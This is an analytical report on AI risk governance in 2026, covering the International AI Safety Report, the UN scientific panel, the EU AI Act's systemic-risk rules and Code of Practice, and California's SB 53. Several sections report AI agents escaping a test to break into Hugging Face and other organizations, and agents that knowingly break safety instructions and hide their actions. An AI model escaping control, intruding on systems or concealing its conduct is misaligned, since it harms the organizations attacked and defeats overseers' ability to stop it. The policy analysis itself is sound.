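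The 2026 report still covers single points of failure, but among the challenges for risk management, in a different chapter from the list of risks. If hospitals, banks and schools all depend on the same few models, one fault can affect all of them at once. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gave the example of several banks that rely on one model, make similar decisions and so destabilize a market. The 2026 report also cites research suggesting that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they process information in similar ways.

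Evidence under the two remaining headings, jobs and autonomy, is limited. Studies in Denmark and the United States found that AI had no effect on overall employment, but other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In one study, clinicians became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumors without AI after using it for several months. Research on AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional contact, has produced mixed results. Bengio and colleagues also consider whether many small losses of autonomy could add up to damage whole institutions, an idea close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. They call this possibility "highly speculative" and say that researchers have no good way to measure it.

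A yearly review also goes out of date quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, the report's lead authors, explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they issued a shorter "Key Update" to the 2025 edition before the next one was ready. The 2026 edition includes only evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the events of the following summer.

### A treaty on democracy and the rule of law

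Neither the summit declarations nor the Safety Report creates legal duties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has written a treaty that would, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Canada and Japan signed on February 11, 2025, the last day of the Paris summit.

The convention requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that seek to stop people from using AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. Parties must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Because these duties belong to the state, they could apply even where voters would struggle to bring a court challenge, as in the invented case of the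 AI assistant that tilted an election.

However, the convention's duties are loosely worded. A party must take measures that "seek to" protect democracy, but it can largely choose which ones. It need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. It must address the risks that private companies create, but may use other appropriate measures instead of applying the convention's rules to them. The practical effect on most AI products will therefore depend on national law.

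The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU ratified on May 15, 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Its ratification counts toward the five but not toward the three, because the EU is not a member. Albania became the 21st signatory in June. At the end of that month, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still showed no date for the convention to enter into force for the EU.

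### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa lead the panel, so Bengio now helps run both of the main international reviews of AI risk.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on July 1, 2026, covers much of what the Safety Report had dropped. Its seven areas include the economy, the environment, human rights and democracy, and personal autonomy. The panel mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma that the Safety Report's writers had raised, in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The risk of catastrophe also returned as a topic. Xinhua's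 *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" as its capabilities increase.

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Governments, companies, civil society groups and individuals had sent more than 1,500 written submissions. The four themes were AI's opportunities and implications, divides between countries, safety, and human rights. Safety was therefore an explicit subject again, a few months after New Delhi. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, when the panel will have a new annual report.

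In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addressed the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In the press release for the panel's first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for losing control of AI, all of which had come together in a real system: a goal that its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do, because better security might not be enough against such agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay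 controllable.

This seems to contradict the Safety Report, which concluded in February that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Part of the difference is in how the two define the term. The Safety Report defined it as a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The UN panel defined it as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system. People stopped the agents in July, so the incident does not meet the first definition, but it comes much closer to the second.

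Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the models. Salvaggio notes that the panel's own preliminary report attributes one kind of harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. Gebru and colleagues made a similar complaint about the pause letter in 2023. The objection is more serious here because governments may copy the panel's definition into laws that have to establish who is responsible.

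Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he argues that governments need science that takes account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political pressure to be credible. This balance is difficult because, at the summits, governments agreed most widely on the text that did not mention any risks, and a panel that wanted equally wide approval would have a reason to leave them out too.

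## The EU AI Act and its list of systemic risks

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding, unlike the summit declarations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to cover damage to democracy. But most leading developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which requires them to assess four risks and leaves them to judge whether others, such as concentration of power, apply to their models.

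### How ChatGPT changed the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by use, but a model that can draft a contract, tutor a child and write software has no single use. If a small company had built a hiring tool on such a model, it would have had to meet the high-risk requirements on data quality and accuracy, although it could neither see nor change how the model was trained. The model's developer, which could do both, would have had almost no duties.

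Member states noticed this problem before most of the public did. On December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, their ministers adopted a joint position that extended some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose AI and left the details to the Commission. Within a few months, tens of millions of people were using ChatGPT, which did not fit the categories in the Commission's proposal, and this technical gap became a political issue.

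In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to require developers themselves to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. That autumn France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on models and preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral. The compromise of December 2023 required every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, and developers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risk as well, but left most of the detail to a code of practice.

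### What counts as a systemic risk

Under Article 3(65) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build products on the model and then to their customers.

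The hypothetical AI assistant that changed the result of an election would probably meet two of these conditions, because it harms society as a whole and reaches millions of people through an ordinary product. The condition about capabilities is harder to meet, because a fairly weak model can also favor a candidate. The developer could therefore argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.

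*Recital 110*, a passage in the Act's introduction, supports a wider reading. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. The recital's examples of systemic risk include major accidents, the disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. They also include biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, models that escape control or copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. According to the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, so they are a matter of degree. On this reading, a very persuasive model with millions of users could pose a systemic risk to elections, even though a less persuasive one might also sway a few voters.

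Article 51 determines which models the rules cover. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps (Sayssa, 2025, *Systemic risk*). A chip that performs 10¹⁵ of these operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed would take less than 12 days.

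By a common rule of thumb, a training run takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens then takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above it.

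This number is practical because a developer can calculate it before training begins. It is a crude measure of danger, though, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. To allow for errors, the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users, and lets a developer whose model is above it try to show that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

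Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development. They must protect the model and the computers that run it against theft and attack. Finally, they must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

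The article does not list the risks developers must assess. Engineers cannot test a model for "risks to society as a whole" without knowing which risks are meant, so the Code of Practice largely determines what companies examine.

### The drafts and the negotiators' protest

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent experts to write the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). The final version of its chapter on systemic risk appeared in July 2025, after three public drafts. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups.

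The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft, that December, still had discrimination on the main list. The third draft, in March 2025, kept four risks on the main list and moved discrimination to a second list, along with various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Companies could choose whether to assess the risks on the second list.

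Eight of the Act's negotiators protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They included Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator for the Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during the final talks. The others were current and former members of the Parliament from the center-right, liberal, social democratic and green groups. They wrote that they had never intended to make addressing these risks voluntary, and that a code could not narrow a law that elected legislators had agreed on.

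Their legal argument was that the experts had confused which models fall under the rules with which risks the developers of those models must assess. A model's capabilities can determine whether the rules apply to it. In the negotiators' view, its developer must then assess all risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, whether or not each one comes from advanced capabilities. They compared this to the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, which identifies the largest platforms by size and then requires them to assess a broad range of risks. The letter also gave examples, such as a leading developer adopting more extreme political positions or making it easier for a foreign state to interfere in an election.

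The wording of the Act gives each side some support. The Act's definition of a systemic risk includes the phrase about high-impact capabilities, so the experts did not invent the restriction. But the negotiators could point to recital 110, which lists harm to democratic processes as a systemic risk and does not suggest that it is optional.

The experts' own reason was that a developer doesn't know how other companies will use its model. This argument is persuasive when applied to some kinds of discrimination. If a landlord uses a general-purpose model to choose tenants, the result depends on the landlord's data and instructions, and the developer may never learn of this use.

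This explanation is less persuasive for a developer with its own chatbot, because that company can see how people use the model. Samwald and colleagues require signatories to monitor their models inside their own products. A developer also doesn't know which customer might want to build a biological weapon, yet that risk stayed on the main list. A better explanation may be that experts can test whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus, but there is no accepted test for whether it weakens a democracy. Smuha pointed out this difficulty of measurement in 2021.

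### The final list

The final Code is somewhat closer to what the negotiators wanted. Signatories must look for other systemic risks, although they still judge for themselves what they find. The search covers five types of risk from the Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories then examine whether each candidate has three "essential characteristics", which correspond to the three conditions in Article 3(65). Four "specified systemic risks" are exempt from this examination, and every signatory has to assess them.

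The table shows where the Code places several of the dangers that lawmakers have debated.

| Danger or factor | Place in the Code | Must every signatory assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents | Specified systemic risk | Yes |
| Loss of control | Specified systemic risk | Yes |
| Cyber offense | Specified systemic risk | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Specified systemic risk | Yes |
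| Damage to democratic processes | Example to draw upon | Only if the company identifies it as systemic |
| Damage to economic security | Example to draw upon | Only if the company identifies it as systemic |
| Concentration of power | Example to draw upon | Only if the company identifies it as systemic |
| Discrimination and loss of privacy | Example to draw upon | Only if the company identifies them as systemic |
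| Offense-defense balance | Possible source of risk | No, but it can inform the assessment of other risks |

Two of the specified risks, weapons and loss of control, had also been the ministers' main concerns in Seoul. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition is close to the UN panel's and broader than the Safety Report's.

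Harmful manipulation covers part of the risk to democracy. It means enabling the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. If the maker of the hypothetical voting assistant wanted candidate B to win, the assistant would fit this description well. If its training data had tilted the answers by accident, the distortion would probably not count as strategic, even though the election result would be the same. The company would then have to consider the danger under democratic processes, where it has more freedom to leave the danger out.

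The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending with the same technology. The Code lists it among many possible sources of risk, along with access to tools and the number of users. A signatory must assess how much its model would help attackers, for instance by lowering the skill needed for a serious cyberattack. The Code does not separately require it to assess whether the model helps defenders even more. This is cautious, because attackers can use a new tool immediately, while a defender such as a hospital may need months to repair its systems.

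### Taking concentration of power through the procedure

The Code leaves much to the company, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can do most of the work of analysts and programmers. Ministries and large firms in several EU countries plan to rely on it, and the developer keeps a stronger version for its own research. The company, or a government that controls it, could gain power that others can no longer check.

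The developer first lists risks that could come from the model and might be systemic. The Code requires it to draw on the examples, so it should at least consider concentration of power. It must also take into account published research, forecasts, past incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office. The developer could still leave concentration of power off the list by arguing that its own power comes from money, computer chips and contracts, and that the model adds little.

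If the risk is on the list, the developer examines its nature. A company that wanted to exclude the risk could make an argument on each of the three essential characteristics.

| Essential characteristic | Case for including the risk | Case for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Only the most capable models can replace whole departments of skilled people | Rich companies and governments can also gain power with weaker models |
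| Significant impact on the EU market | Ministries and large firms would depend on one supplier | Customers could still move to a competitor |
| Can spread at scale through the value chain | Each product that uses the model increases the dependence | The stronger version stays inside the company and has no customers |

The last and most troubling argument for leaving the risk out is that the idea of a value chain fits a developer that sells its best model better than one that keeps it to itself. Yet the developer that keeps its model may gain more power.

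At least three of the Code's six "contributing characteristics" also count in favor of including concentrated power, because it is difficult to reverse, a small number of people can bring it about, and it can lead to other systemic risks. Several of the listed sources of risk are present too, including the ability to automate AI research and the number of business users. But the Code does not explain how to weigh these factors. The developer decides from its own analysis whether the risk is systemic.

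The developer then sends the AI Office a report on the model. It must describe how it searched for risks and justify its account of the systemic risks it found. The documentation rules do not expressly require the developer to explain why it rejected each of the other risks it considered. A well-prepared official could ask for an explanation, but only if the report shows that the developer considered the risk.

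If concentration of power were included, the rules for assessing it would still be more flexible than those for cyber offense. For each specified risk, such as cyber offense, the developer must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and say which safeguards each level requires. Hypothetical levels for cyber offense might range from finding known software flaws to breaking into a well-defended company without human help. For other systemic risks, the developer may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. For example, it could promise that no customer will have exclusive use of the model, and treat the risk of concentrated power as acceptable as long as it keeps that promise.

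The procedure has safeguards. Signatories must interpret the list in good faith when its meaning is in doubt, and the Code endorses a precautionary approach where scientific data are missing. Following the Code is also not conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act, so the Commission could decide that concentration of power is a systemic risk under Article 3(65) and that a signatory broke the law by ignoring it.

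Giving companies this discretion is defensible, because the Code mentions more than a dozen examples and a duty to assess all of them for every model would probably produce many pages of standard text that nobody reads. But concentration of power is a bad candidate for discretion, because it is the one example where the company doing the assessment may itself be the danger. A developer has commercial and legal reasons to prevent its model from helping terrorists, but much less reason to conclude that it is becoming too powerful.

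### Later dates for the rules that protect individuals

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most of its high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Less than a month before that date, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start for these uses to December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned.

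The Omnibus explains that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the necessary authorities, which made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected. This justifies some delay, because it is hard for a company to prove that it meets a standard that does not yet exist. But the delay means that the EU can enforce its rules on dangers to society before most of its rules on harm to identifiable people. Someone refused credit by a biased system in 2026 can still turn to data protection and discrimination law, but the system's supplier does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality or human oversight.

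The delay also weakens the experts' reason for making discrimination an optional risk in the Code. Leaving that risk to the companies that use a model is justified only if other rules apply to those companies, and the most relevant rules are more than a year away.

The Omnibus strengthens some protections for individuals and weakens others. It bans AI systems that people use to make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of others without their consent. It also lets more companies process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. But employers no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, and only have to take measures to support such knowledge.

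### Enforcement by a small office

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission can also require changes and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have more time to comply for models that were already on the market before August 2025.

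Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in another way.

The AI Office has few people for this work. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar number for the unit that will use the new powers. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter safety rules, wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would be reasonable for such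 a small team, although the companies it left alone might then take the rules less seriously.

The Commission also faces political pressure from the United States. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Touzet's group and other organizations responded by publicly urging the Commission to use its new powers early. Touzet thought the first three to six months would influence enforcement for years.

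The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened separate channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. The channels partly solve a problem that Smuha found in the 2021 proposal, which gave citizens no right to complain to the supervisory authority.

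Virkkunen described the requests two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, without naming the companies. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, whether they act on outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that does not reply can expect another request and then a fine.

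Virkkunen mentioned no questions about elections, economic security or concentrated power. This is understandable in the first month of enforcement, especially after a summer of security failures. It also suggests that the office will give most of its attention to the specified risks, since a small staff can more easily check whether a company ran a required test than argue over whether it should have identified another risk.

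### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of the Act

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had done so after escaping from a test. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to three other organizations.

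At the end of July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe's response had been "silence". TechTimes' *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026) quotes an official as saying on July 31 that the two companies had informed the Commission of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public". Officials also said that day that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The alliance's complaint is fair only as a criticism of what the Commission said in public. A more serious weakness is that the Commission depended on the companies to tell it what had happened.

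The Commission spoke much more sharply in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the Commission had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent them formal requests, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews.

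Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's coverage is unclear because it grew out of product-safety law, which mainly regulates what a company puts on the market. A model in a laboratory is not yet for sale, although it can already do damage outside. However, Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, and signatories of the Code accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

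One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face case was OpenAI's flagship at the time, and the other was unreleased. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had a duty to report the incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the rule. The duty would probably be harder to establish for an attack by an unreleased model alone. Such an attack could also be more dangerous, since developers often test their strongest models with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

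The duty to report also depends on how serious an incident is, and the Act is not entirely clear about how serious it must be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. But when a company can decide that an incident is not serious enough to report, the regulator may never hear of the incidents it would need to examine to check that judgment.

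According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission put more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, several safety organizations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market.

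The signatories of that letter also warned that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the amount of computing used in training and the results of safety tests. An understated computing figure could keep a model outside the systemic-risk rules, and an incomplete test report could make a dangerous model look acceptable. The AI Office would need skilled staff to detect either, but the extra posts the Commission has requested still depend on the 2027 budget.

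## California, New York and Congress: laws that define catastrophe by deaths and dollars

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so most of its binding rules come from the states. In 2024, Colorado adopted a law against discrimination by AI systems, but repealed it before it took effect. California and New York regulate the companies that train the most capable models, but their laws cover only disasters above a stated number of deaths, injuries or dollars in damage. The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader and includes harm to society as a whole. Members of Congress and the heads of two AI companies have proposed stricter limits, but none had become law by early December 2026.

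### Colorado's repealed law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of May 2024 was one of the first comprehensive state laws on AI, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. It dealt with harm to identifiable people, such as a job applicant or a borrower whom a biased program turns down. The act required companies that built or used "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent this kind of discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists their other duties, including yearly impact assessments, a risk management program and a notice to the state's attorney general about any discrimination.

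Governor Jared Polis signed the law with "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC, and legislators later postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Businesses complained that it was broad and expensive to follow. In spring 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. The attorney general promised not to enforce the law while legislators worked on a replacement. Polis signed the replacement on May 14 (Byte Back, 2026).

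The new law starts on January 1, 2027 and applies to automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. Companies must make disclosures and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. The law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, although DLA Piper (2026) notes that the state's existing anti-discrimination law applies to these tools. A rejected applicant can therefore still sue, but the company no longer has to search for bias before anyone complains. Applicants usually know only their own result, while ProPublica needed the scores of more than 7,000 people to find a pattern in COMPAS.

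### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Developers of the most advanced AI models would have had to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. They would also have needed yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes. The definition also covered other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

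Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, although a small specialized model could be just as dangerous, and that it might therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based on better evidence.

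The objection about risky settings resembles the EU's original approach, which regulated AI by use. The objection is reasonable for hiring tools but weaker for a model that could help make a biological weapon, because the developer can test for that ability before anyone has chosen a use. The objection about size also became somewhat weaker a year later, when Newsom signed a law that again applies to models based on the computing power used to train them.

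That law, Wiener's SB 53, followed a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto. An earlier version described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured and required outside audits from 2030. The final version lowered the threshold to more than 50 people and dropped the audit requirement. Late amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made confidential companies' assessments of the models they use internally, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

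### The definition and the duties

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It would cover a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The total includes any later training by the developer.

The statute's text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must involve either "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or over $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must also arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

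- It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, from "lawful activity of the federal government", and from a combination of programs to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. This exclusion is practical because a large AI company's value can change by more than $1 billion in a day for reasons unrelated to safety.

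The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a report on each new model | All; large ones must summarize their risk assessments |
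| Send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | All |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All |
| Let safety staff report violations and catastrophic dangers without retaliation | All; large ones must provide an anonymous channel |

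Only the attorney general can seek fines for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules, and the fines apply only to large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million a year.

SB 53 sets no limit on how much risk a company may take. A developer can comply easily with an undemanding framework but can be fined for failing to keep ambitious promises, so the law gives companies some reason to promise less. Publication gives them some reason to promise more, because customers, journalists and competitors can compare the frameworks.

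### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the original New York bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Fines started at $10 million and rose to $30 million for later violations.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreement reduced the fines to $1 million and $3 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Hochul signed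 the final amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended act defines catastrophic risk as SB 53 does and has the same requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. New York differs mainly in enforcement. It allows 72 hours for reporting an incident, and a new office in its financial services department will supervise developers and write detailed rules. That office may be able to adapt the law faster than California can. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but its review need not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

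Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The narrow definition of catastrophe is therefore the usual American one for now, and its gaps extend beyond California.

### Four cases under the definition

The cases below are invented, and all involve models large enough for SB 53 to apply. The power grid appears twice because the result depends on who directs the attack.

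| Case | Large enough? | Single incident? | Listed cause? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent attacks a power grid by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hackers direct an AI model in the same attack | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI persuasion changes an election result | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Similar trading models cause a market crash | Doubtful | Arguably | No | No |
| A company gains unchecked political power | No | No | No | No |

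In the power grid case, an unsupervised AI agent breaks into a utility's network and cuts the power for four winter days. Sixty people die from the cold or because medical equipment fails. More than 50 people have died in a single incident, and an unsupervised cyberattack is a listed cause, so this is a catastrophic risk if a developer could foresee it.

Suppose that hackers carry out the same attack, using the model to find weaknesses and write code while they check each step. The same 60 people die, but the list does not include supervised cyberattacks. A model that helps people do harm counts only when the harm involves a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. SB 1047 would probably have covered both attacks, because its definition included models that gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. The omission is hard to justify, since someone who wants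 to cut off a city's power has good reason to supervise the work.

In the election case, an AI assistant leaned toward candidate B and changed 12,000 votes. Nobody died and no property was lost, so there is no harm that the law counts. Even if riots after the election killed 60 people, those deaths would not qualify, because political persuasion is not among the causes the law lists. That could change if the assistant had escaped its developer's control and favored B against instructions, but a court would still have to decide whether the votes and the riots were a single incident.

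In the trading case, twenty investment funds use models so similar that they all sell on the same morning, and shares lose $2 trillion in value. None of that loss counts, because the law excludes falls in share prices. Losses on bonds might count, since the statute's definition of property includes "intangible property". But every model did what its owner wanted and committed no crime, so the losses have none of the causes the law lists. If one unsupervised trading agent defrauded investors of $1.1 billion, the risk would qualify as theft by false pretense, though the damage would be far smaller.

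In the last case, ministries and large firms come to depend on one company's model until nobody can effectively oppose the company. This takes years and involves no deaths or damaged property, so it meets none of the law's conditions. If the federal government lawfully used the model to increase its own power, the law would explicitly exclude that risk.

The definition also affects whistleblowers. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a violation of SB 53 or a danger that comes from a catastrophic risk. An employee who learned that executives planned to use a model to gain political control would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and would be little help if the plan were legal.

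### The Hugging Face break-in and the reporting threshold

The law's first serious test came in the summer of 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency services office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

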